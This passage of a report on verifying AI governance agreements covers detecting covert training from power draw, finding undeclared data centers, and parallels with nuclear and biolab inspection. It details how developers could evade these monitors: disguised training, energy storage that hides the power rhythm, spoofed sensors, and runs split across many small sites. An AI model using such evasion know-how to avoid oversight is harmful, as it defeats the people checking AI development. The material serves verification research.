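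Gargiulo and Kulp's software classified 97 percent of recordings correctly as training, inference or work unrelated to AI, even for models that were not among the examples it learned from. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of training recordings for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule aimed at the parameter update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent.

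Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors that NVIDIA already builds into its chips to record nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the flow of data in and out. They ran about 1,400 tests on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200 used in large data centers. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training. One reading a second was enough because the sensors also measure things a power meter can't, such as memory use.

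For the most difficult disguised workloads, accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent. The table compares the three experiments, but some of its percentages are for accuracy and others are for detection. Accuracy is the share of all workloads that the software identified correctly, while detection is the share of training workloads that it found.

| Experiment | Source of the readings | Readings a second | Length of recording | Result without disguise | Result for the hardest disguise |
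|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated meter for a whole facility | 20 (2 are enough) | 5 minutes | 96 to 100% detected | 27% detected in 5 minutes, 87% in a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 10 million | 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | 48 to 88% detected, at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside the chip | 1 | 30 seconds | 98.2% accuracy | 43 to 87% accuracy |

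The built-in sensors are the cheapest option because they need no new equipment. But the operator controls the software that reads them, so a dishonest operator could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the hardware prevents this. Built-in sensors suit a cloud company checking its own customers, because the company, rather than the customer, controls the machines. An inspector who distrusts the company would do better with an external probe, but that would require access to the server hall and probably continuous on-site monitoring. A meter on the facility's power supply is less intrusive, but its evidence is the least tested of the three.

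### Recordings from many chips at once

Some measurements cover more than a single chip but less than a whole facility. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues recorded the power draw of AI jobs at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, taking ten readings a second on up to 16 servers with four H100s each, or 64 chips.

During fine-tuning of a language model with 70 billion parameters, the power draw swung as the servers alternated between computing and communication. The swings grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected when machines work in step. This supports an important assumption of the simulation, although the test's 64 chips are very few compared with the tens of thousands in a large run.

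In the same recordings, the power draw of 16 servers training an image model swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. Much of this variation occurred when the software paused training to evaluate the model, which takes much longer than a single training step. A detector built to look for one cycle a second would have to allow for these interruptions.

For inference, Vercellino and colleagues measured only one server. At 25 requests a second, its average draw leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts, with sudden drops. They could not show whether such fluctuations cancel out across thousands of servers. They also calculated the power draw of whole facilities, but in one-minute steps, which are far too long to show the rhythm.

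Choukse and colleagues provide the best evidence from a large run. In their recording from racks of H100s, most of the power fluctuation is between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The tracker searches only from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, so it might miss a run with unusually slow steps. Some of the higher-frequency fluctuation may come from abrupt changes in power within a slower cycle.

The simulation's inference model is less well supported than its training model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham based its structure on how serving systems schedule requests, but they assumed the size of the fluctuations. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the tracker will raise more false alarms. It is also unclear how well the tracker would detect reinforcement learning, because the rhythm may appear only while the chips update the model and not while they generate answers. Settling these questions would require recordings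 from an external meter at a site with many chips and a known workload. The three researchers plan such a study but don't yet have the equipment.

### What a positive result proves

A positive result shows that much of a site's power draw follows a steady cycle like that of training, but it doesn't prove that anyone is training a model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five loads that produced no trained model, including an ordinary program with a repeating cycle, a power controller that switched up and down, and inference requests that arrived in regular pulses. They tested three classification methods that used several features of the power draw, and every method labeled all five loads as training in at least 97 percent of recordings.

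Some of these cycles occur in normal operation. On an A100, the researchers measured an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz from the chip's power management. This source should matter less at a large site, where thousands of controllers would not be synchronized. Large batches of inference work that start together could be harder to rule out as a source. A regulator could keep a list of known harmless cycles for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Compiling the list would require access to the equipment.

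More frequent readings would not solve the problem entirely. One of the five simulated loads carried out every part of a training step and then discarded the result. Its power draw would be identical to that of real training, so no software could distinguish the two using only meter readings.

Permitted training can also cause alarms. A law that restricts only very large runs would let a company fine-tune models or train smaller ones, and the steps in those jobs have a rhythm too. In the simulation, such jobs seldom caused an alarm because they had only a tenth of the peak computing power. If a site used most of its chips for permitted fine-tuning, an alarm would correctly indicate training but would not show whether the company had broken the law.

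A regulator could still use an alarm as a reason to ask for records. If a company had declared that a site only served customers, it would need to explain a strong training rhythm that lasted for days. The regulator would learn very little from the same rhythm at a site with many declared training jobs.

### Equipment that smooths the swings

The regular power swings that might help regulators identify training are a problem for utilities. Power plants and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a large load that rises and falls at one of them can cause growing oscillations, which in the worst case damage generators. Utilities may therefore limit how quickly a site's demand can change and how much of its fluctuation can fall within certain frequencies. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes connection requirements that restrict the size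 and frequency of these swings. According to *EasyRider*, some data center projects have been refused because of the instability that training can cause.

Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth the swings. Software can give the chips useless calculations to do during the exchange. This slowed training by less than 5 percent in their tests, but it wastes electricity. The chips can also hold their power above a set minimum, a feature NVIDIA offers on its GB200 chips. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of the chip's rated power, the run used 10.5 percent more energy. Finally, energy storage in the racks can charge during the exchange and discharge while the chips compute, which wastes little electricity but requires more hardware.

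Companies have begun to use these methods. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that the company adopted a software method after testing it on real training jobs. Oracle considers NVIDIA's built-in feature impractical in the long term because it wears out after one or two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues, who include NVIDIA engineers, call the feature's expected life reasonable compared with a chip's usual five years.

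How much power smoothing hinders detection depends on the method. Setting a minimum power level reduces the swings in a chip's draw but doesn't remove them. On the GB200, the draw can still vary between 90 and 110 percent of the chip's rated power. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham partly filled the dips in power in their simulations, their tracker detected every run, so this kind of smoothing may leave enough of the rhythm to detect.

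Energy storage is a more serious problem for detection. In a test of the *EasyRider* prototype, a rack's power fell suddenly by 80 percent, but its draw from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds. Smoothing of this kind would largely hide a rhythm of one cycle a second from the grid side. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes another power supply for the same purpose. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a power system that suppressed at least 90 percent of the swing at frequencies around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, and detection fell to between 45 and 63 percent. They did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load.

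A regulator could place the meter between the storage and the chips, where the power still rises and falls. A meter on the storage equipment would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to be there too, and the method loses the advantage of staying outside the server hall. The largest runs cause the largest swings, so the sites of most interest to an AI regulator also have the strongest reason to install smoothing equipment. The regulator would have to know what smoothing equipment a site has before treating the absence of a rhythm as evidence that nobody is training there.

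### Energy and the amount of computation

The rhythm can suggest that training is taking place, but it doesn't show how large the run is. Total energy might seem to fill the gap, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, test how well a regulator could use energy to check a company's declaration of how much computing it had done. They start from a simple relation:

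power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only total power. The energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them and the voltage at which it runs. Overhead, including cooling and idle equipment, also varies, so the same total can mean very different amounts of computation. Unlike the Soviet uranium plant that the CIA studied, a data center has no fixed ratio of output to power.

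From this relation, the researchers derive a limit on the undeclared work that a power record can't rule out:

undeclared operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per operation

The undeclared work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The researchers express the result as a share of the operations the chips could perform at full speed in the declared number format. With measurements from A100s, the share was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed one because chips process some number formats faster than others. The worst case combines the least favorable value of each uncertain quantity, so it may overstate what is possible. But in an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues showed that undeclared work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity could leave the total energy unchanged.

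The limit is much tighter when the regulator has more access. In the most favorable case, which includes rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the share fell to 0.059. All these figures assume that the declared work took place, which the regulator can't confirm with a power meter.

As a rough illustration, 10,000 H100s could perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at their 16-bit peak. If the A100 results applied to them, a share of 0.41 of that total would be about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A share of 0.059 would be about 4.5 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. To rule out an undeclared run above the threshold at a site of this size, a regulator would therefore need much more access than a meter on the power line provides.

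## Finding facilities that nobody has declared

A regulator can put a meter on a data center only if it knows the data center exists. A developer could follow the rules at every declared site and train a forbidden model at an undeclared one. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem since the early 1990s. In the best-known nuclear and laboratory cases, the decisive lead came from an informant, a spy agency or a local official who noticed something odd. Satellite images helped mainly after investigators had a reason to look at a particular place.

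### Why uranium plants became harder to find

The Soviet plant in the Urals used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The lighter atoms, which reactors and bombs need, pass through slightly more easily. Such a plant was hard to hide because the pumps use a lot of electricity and the equipment fills a very large building. According to IEER (2005), an American research institute, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was then the largest industrial building in the world. Planners chose Tennessee partly because its coal and hydroelectric plants could supply the power.

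A gas centrifuge separates the atoms by spinning the gas very fast. A modern centrifuge plant uses about a fiftieth as much electricity as a diffusion plant with the same output. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, considers a plant with 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani design. It could make 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. It would draw about 200 kW and cover about 500 square meters, the area of two tennis courts, so an analyst would be very unlikely to pick it out in a satellite image.

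Other signals are weak too. The gas inside a centrifuge plant is below atmospheric pressure, so a leaking pipe draws air in and releases very little uranium for inspectors to collect. The motors give off a faint magnetic field, but Habib estimates that instruments could detect it from at most 3 kilometers away, and only from a few hundred meters if the motors had thick metal casings. Inspectors could use these instruments to check a suspected building but not to search a country. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004) wrote that a government could also divide its centrifuges among several sites.

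The largest AI training runs currently resemble gaseous diffusion plants in needing hundreds of megawatts and very large buildings. But if the energy efficiency of chips keeps improving at the recent rate of 1.34 times a year, a run of a given size will need a fiftieth of today's power in about 13 years. Better algorithms also shrink the run needed for a given ability, and Parshall estimates that this reduction is currently about threefold a year. Together, the two trends would cut the power needed for that ability fiftyfold in less than three years. A regulator who wanted to control models of a certain ability might therefore have to find much smaller sites within a few years.

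### How Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar came to light

The IAEA's search for undeclared nuclear activities grew out of the discovery of Iraq's secret program in the early 1990s, according to *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*. The agency set up its own satellite imagery unit in 2001. The unit's analysts use images to plan inspections of declared sites and to look for undeclared ones, according to *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015).

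The enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran, became public in August 2002, when an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that the government was secretly building a nuclear site there, which the group described as a plant for making reactor fuel. Independent analysts in Washington then found the construction in commercial satellite images and concluded that December that it was probably an enrichment plant instead. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. Without the group's announcement, the analysts would have had little reason to examine that stretch of desert.

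In September 2020, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization announced a new underground facility, and analysts at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, set out to find it. According to Planet Labs, which sold them the images, they used daily low-resolution pictures to spot new construction near Natanz and then ordered a sharper picture of that area. This time the search led the analysts to a new location, but an official had already announced the facility.

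Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant on September 21, 2009, and four days later the American, British and French leaders accused it of hiding the site. American officials said that their intelligence agencies had watched Fordow for several years and that Iran disclosed it only after learning that the site was no longer secret. The IAEA later reported that commercial satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Anyone could have bought those images, but tunnel entrances in a mountainside don't show whether the tunnels will hold centrifuges, missiles or ordinary supplies.

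Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, with its false roof, was even harder to identify. American officials said in 2008 that their analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was. They became confident that it was a reactor in the spring of 2007, after obtaining photographs that Israeli agents had reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer. The IAEA learned of the site only after Israel had bombed it, and in 2011 concluded that it was very likely a reactor.

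In all three cases, governments with spy agencies had information that the IAEA and the public lacked. The cases are also a biased sample because they include only sites that were found, so we can't use them to estimate what share of secret plants investigators discover.

Searchers also mistake ordinary buildings for nuclear sites. NTI's *Commercial Satellite Imagery* recounts that a former IAEA official told the Associated Press that Syria was building a centrifuge plant like one that Pakistan's A. Q. Khan had supplied to Libya, but the building turned out to be a cotton textile factory. Pabian's other examples include a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like the start of a reactor but was for a hotel. NTI points out that a claim about a secret plant is far easier to check once someone identifies its location.

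### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in central California, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to have no active business. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory belonging to Prestige Biotech, a company that dealt in medical test kits. Officials found nearly 1,000 laboratory mice and containers labeled with the names of at least 20 infectious agents.

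The officer was there to enforce building rules. No federal program would have led inspectors to the site, because the government tracks only laboratories that register or receive federal funding. Federal health officials examined the labels on the containers and reported no sign of select agents. A congressional committee later criticized them for not testing the samples, since some containers had no label and the labels on others could have been wrong.

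Federal prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the laboratory, in 2023. At the end of January 2026, police and the FBI, acting on a tip, searched a house in Las Vegas linked to him. They found refrigerators and laboratory equipment in the garage and took away more than 1,000 samples for testing. Zhu had been in custody for over two years by then, so the investigation of the first site had not quickly led the authorities to the second.

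A garage with a few refrigerators uses about as much electricity as neighboring buildings and looks like them from above. To find sites that small, inspectors depend on neighbors, employees and local officials. A large data center is easier to detect from its electricity use and overhead images, but the question is how large it has to be for inspectors to find it that way.

### Detectability by size

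Koopmanschap and Barten examine what would distinguish data centers of three sizes from the buildings around them, assuming the operators are not trying to hide.

| IT power | Approximate number of H100s | Usual cooling equipment | Chance of recognizing it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly detectable |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
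| 0.1 MW | 100 | Ordinary packaged air conditioners | No distinctive exterior |

The argument depends on the cooling equipment being too big for its building. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square meters. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they mostly serve buildings much bigger than that. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building would therefore look unusual.

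A 1 MW data center has no cooling towers. At 0.1 MW, the whole data center fits into a 12-meter container and uses a kind of air conditioner found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. The boundary at 10 MW is less sharp than it appears in the table, because some AI data centers use air-cooled chillers even at hundreds of megawatts. An analyst would have to recognize those by the number of chillers rather than their type.

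Power records become less useful in the same way. A steady load of 10 MW is obvious to the utility, but smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. Federal statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. At 0.1 MW, a data center is one of very many mid-sized commercial customers.

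The direct evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a single test of a program by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) that classifies satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognized every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are weak evidence about small data centers in general. A program that finds half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the experiment shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest size that a more determined search could find.

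Finding a data center in a whole country is also harder than recognizing one in a test. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. A program that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand would leave analysts with about 5,900 false alarms to check by other means.

A more recent test suggests that automatic searches are still unreliable. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) measures how well general-purpose models for satellite images recognize different kinds of infrastructure. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of real sites that a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect program scores 1. With a simple classifier trained on top of each model, the best scores were 0.51 for data centers and 0.25 for power plants. If the two shares were equal, a program scoring 0.51 would miss about half the data centers, and about half its alarms would be wrong.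 A program built specifically for data centers might do better.

Thermal images could reduce false alarms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling never stop, while most buildings warm and cool. The idea is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it for searching a large area.

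All these limits get worse if someone is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents could then go undiscovered, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They caution that this part of their analysis is very uncertain, partly because intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

### Why a missing site is not necessarily a hidden one

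On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its public list of data centers covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. That interval puts 21 to 70 percent of capacity at sites Epoch AI has not listed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier figure of 15 percent for the list's coverage.

Most of those sites are probably not secret. Epoch AI covers the largest data centers first, mainly in the United States. With some exceptions, it leaves out those that opened before 2024, although many of them hold AI chips. It also notes that sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. The Federation of American Scientists finds that public listings vary in completeness and accuracy. A data center can be missing from such a list even though its owner advertises it, the utility bills it and the local government taxes it.

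Epoch AI's list leaves out so much of the world's AI computing capacity that the missing share could easily include a secret site. The listed sites have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. If the rest of the world's AI chips need power in the same proportion, they use about 18 gigawatts more. One percent of that would be 180 megawatts, enough for about 180,000 H100s. A public list would have to be far more complete before anyone could use its gaps to infer anything about hidden data centers.

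Chip sales provide a different check. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had made 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

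They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit isn't very useful, because a million H100s in one place would need about 1,000 MW, as much as the largest sites known today. The same chips could instead be spread across 62,500 sites of 16 chips each. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be.

Records from companies that supply parts other than chips could help find the addresses of undeclared data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers contain many other specialized components, so the companies that sell those components may know of sites that a government doesn't. It recommends combining their records with satellite images, news reports and social media posts to identify suspect sites, then inspecting them. Inspectors may not have the legal right to enter those sites.

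Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a search for hidden sites would matter most at the start of an agreement. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, only chips made before the agreement could be in unknown places, and those would become outdated. But if the tracking failed, the search would have to continue indefinitely.

### Searching the power grid

A developer would have few places to hide a single data center large enough for a very big training run. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^27 FLOP over two years needs about 20,000 H100s and an average of 32 MW. To keep that load below a fifth of a larger electricity customer's consumption, the developer would need a host that used more than 150 MW. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories, so inspectors could visit all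 of them.

A developer could instead divide the run among many small sites. With DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before exchanging results with the others, so the sites communicate much less than in ordinary training. Parshall asks whether the American power grid's existing meters could reveal such a network. He assumes sites of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered.

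Each site's two servers, with eight chips apiece, have a combined rating of 20.4 kW, and real jobs use about 80 percent of that, or 16 kW. Ordinary air conditioning adds about 60 percent, for a total of 26 kW. An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so even a site this small would be conspicuous in a private home.

It would also stand out in a commercial building with its own meter. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, but most use far more during working hours than at night. Parshall measures this with the load factor, average power divided by peak power, which is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a site that trains models around the clock. A regulator could ask utilities which customers have a load factor that stays above 0.9.

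The length of the list is uncertain. Of 796 real meters at buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, six passed the test in a typical month. If those meters were representative, about 3,700 of the country's 492,000 buildings of that size would pass. Most of the meters are on campus buildings, so the true number could be well below that. In a government computer model of the same 492,000 buildings, only about eight passed. Inspectors could manage a list of either length.

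Faster meters might also detect the repeating pattern in power draw that training produces. Parshall added the recorded power draw of training jobs to meter recordings from two research campuses in California. His software found the jobs in every hour of some recordings and almost never in others, depending on where the meter was and how the site was wired. False alarms are the larger obstacle to a national search. One false alarm a day on each of the roughly 200,000 local distribution lines in the United States would add up to about six million a month.

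### How many buildings inspectors would have to visit

Meter readings are least useful when a small site shares a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice any site that used more than a fifth of this host's power and miss any that used less. To go unnoticed, a 26 kW site would then need a host that averaged at least 128 kW, and about 235,000 places in the United States qualify. Meter readings couldn't narrow these down, so inspectors would have to choose among them at random.

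The number of visits depends on how many sites the developer needs. At 40 percent utilization, a site with 16 H100s can perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in two years. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs 13 sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 124, or 131 once Parshall allows for the extra work of training across separate sites.

Suppose that inspectors visit a random 2.3 percent of the 235,000 hosts over the two years. Any one site has a 97.7 percent chance of escaping. The chance that all 131 escape is 0.977 multiplied by itself 131 times, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The general formula is:

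visits = hosts × [1 − (1 − detection goal)^(1 ÷ sites)] ÷ chance that a visit succeeds

With 235,000 hosts, a goal of 0.95, 131 sites and visits that always succeed, the formula gives about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. With 13 sites, inspectors have to visit 20.6 percent of the hosts, or about 24,000 a year. Parshall's figures in the table differ slightly because he used a more exact number of hosts.

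| Size of training run | Sites of 16 chips | Visits a year if every visit succeeds | Visits a year if half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

A program to find networks of 10^25 FLOP would need nearly as many inspections a year as OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, makes (about 30,000). A program for 10^26 FLOP would need far fewer. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding any one of them would expose the violation.

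The number of visits inspectors need to make each year depends little on the two-year period. A developer who wanted to finish in a quarter of the time would need about four times as many sites, and inspectors would have a quarter of the time to find one. The extra sites would make one easier to find, which nearly offsets the shorter search.

Other assumptions matter more. The calculation for each row assumes that inspectors know how large the hidden sites are. If they had to cover every size from 16 to 2,048 chips, Parshall's estimate for 10^26 FLOP would rise from 2,649 visits a year to 6,748, and the estimate for 10^25 FLOP would rise from 24,112 to 39,966. Inspectors could also visit a hidden site and mistake its AI servers for ordinary ones, and no one has measured how often that would happen.

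The assumption about utilities is also optimistic. Parshall tested a very simple check that flags a meter when its monthly consumption rises by a fifth and stays up for six months. The check missed 17 to 26 percent of the sites it should have caught, and adding those sites to the pool raised the number of random visits needed by a factor of 1.9. If half the visits failed as well, inspectors would need about 10,000 visits a year for 10^26 FLOP and about 92,000 for 10^25. The larger figure is three times the number of visits OSHA makes. Better checks would probably reduce these numbers, but Parshall has not yet measured by how much.

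The method also requires that sites take their power from the grid and that inspectors can trust the meters. Parshall leaves on-site generation for later work. Trusting the meters is reasonable when a government searches its own country for a private developer's data center, but much less so under an international agreement, where the government that controls the utilities might also be hiding the data center.

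Besides random visits, leads could come from people who know about the sites. A network of 131 sites would need about 131 hosts, willing or deceived, and each site would need electricians, an internet connection, and a technician roughly once a year. Natanz and the Las Vegas house came to public attention because someone talked, and a large network would involve many more people who could do the same.

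### Stolen electricity in British Columbia

Utilities have already searched for hidden loads of about this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 97 MW. Parshall estimates from police records that there were about 4,000 sites, each typically using 20 to 40 kW.

The provincial utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and began comparing the electricity that entered each part of its network with the total on customers' meters. After an allowance for normal losses, any difference had to be unmetered use. By December 2015 the system used 9,116 measuring points. BC Hydro says it reduced theft by more than 80 percent, although an opposition politician disputed its figures at the time.

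Comparing network and customer readings explains only part of the decline in theft. BC Hydro reported that theft had been declining since 2012, but it began adding the network instruments to its theft detection system only in October 2014. The earlier gains came from the smart meters and from analysis of unusual readings. Comparing the readings also detects only electricity that nobody pays for, so a data center that paid its own bill, or used power that a larger customer paid for, would leave no gap between the two totals.

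Even after an 80 percent reduction, growers would still have been stealing about 19 MW, enough to power more than 700 sites of 16 chips each. A network of 131 sites might still not have survived. If each site had an independent 80 percent chance of discovery, the chance that all 131 escaped would be practically zero. But the chances would probably not be independent. The growers who escaped were presumably better hidden than those BC Hydro caught, and a developer could use the same precautions at every site, so a weakness in the search would protect the whole network.

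## Inspection inside the facility

Once inspectors know where a facility is, they can ask to enter and compare the owner's declaration with the equipment and records. Nuclear inspectors weigh material, and laboratory inspectors check pathogen inventories. Data center inspectors could count chips, but they would also want to know how the chips had been used since the last visit.

### Resident inspectors at American reactors

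American power reactors have government inspectors on site all year. The NRC has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They normally move on after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the operator. The operator must give them an office and let them go, without notice, wherever its own employees can go. The inspectors watch the control room, walk through the plant, check repairs and read maintenance records. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as fire protection and security.

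The NRC grades each problem by its importance to safety, on a four-color scale from green to red. If a finding is green, the operator repairs the problem under its own program. More serious findings lead to extra inspections, and the NRC can also fine the operator or order it to shut the reactor down.

Even inspectors stationed at a plant full-time can miss a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Only a lining about a centimeter thick still held in the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The reactor stayed shut for two years, and the NRC fined the owner $5.45 million.

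### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

Resident inspectors look for unsafe conditions, while IAEA inspectors look for missing material. According to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, IAEA inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material in time, and to verify that a state's declarations are correct and complete. A significant quantity is roughly what a country would need for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The sooner someone could turn the material into a weapon, the faster inspectors need to detect a loss. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) gives a goal of one month.

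IAEA inspection starts with the facility's design, which the state supplies. Inspectors compare it with the actual building during construction and afterwards, looking for undeclared pipes or rooms that an operator could use to remove material unseen.

Inspectors then check the accounts. The operator records every receipt and shipment of nuclear material, and about once a year it measures everything on site. The difference between the records and the measurement is the material unaccounted for:

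material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If the measured amount is 548 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken them, or the scales may have been slightly off. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel, a 1 percent measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Weighing alone therefore can't rule out a diversion at the largest plants. A power reactor is easier to check because its fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count.

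Inspectors are absent most of the time, so they leave seals and cameras behind. If a seal on a container is intact, they don't need to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls an unbroken chain of such evidence "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can identify single particles of uranium and measure their enrichment. An operator who has enriched uranium beyond the declared level would find it very hard to remove every trace.

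In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. For 2024 the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of just over two per location. Inspectors visit sites with sensitive material far more often than that, and many other sites less often.

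A standard safeguards agreement mostly gives inspectors access to places the state has declared. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that many states have accepted, requires broader declarations and lets inspectors visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors used this kind of access in 2019 and 2020 to take samples at three undeclared locations in Iran. They found uranium particles at all three, as the Director General of the IAEA recounted in June 2025.

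Even with the protocol, the IAEA often can't say that a state has no hidden activities. An IAEA statement for 2024, reproduced by Energy Jobline (2025), lists 61 states that the IAEA was still evaluating for hidden activities. For another 31, which had no Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA drew a conclusion only about declared material.

### When inspectors lose access

If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states. The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, but the IAEA can't impose penalties. In June 2025 the board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the board discusses the finding against Iran.

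A year later, the IAEA (2026) said it still had no access to the bombed facilities and had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there. That material includes about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA could not draw a conclusion about this material for 2025, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). By then, the gap in inspections was about twelve times the one-month goal.

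In late June 2026, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim peace accord between the United States and Iran gave inspectors access. They would first check whether the old seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Two days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to let inspectors in. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, maintains that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but inspectors still need Iran's cooperation to enter the sites.

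### Select agent inspections

Inspectors from the US select agent program visit a laboratory before registering it and again before renewing its registration, typically every three years. They may also come to approve a new room, follow up on an earlier problem or review a BSL-4 laboratory, and some visits are unannounced. They check the containment equipment, the security plan, the list of people with access and the inventory of agents.

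The Federal Select Agent Program conducted 196 inspections in 2024 and had 230 registered organizations at the end of that year. Its summary for 2025, published in June 2026, counts inspection reports instead of visits. Inspectors issued 164 final reports, on average 19 business days after the inspection (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). The number of reports may be lower than usual because government funding lapsed during the year.

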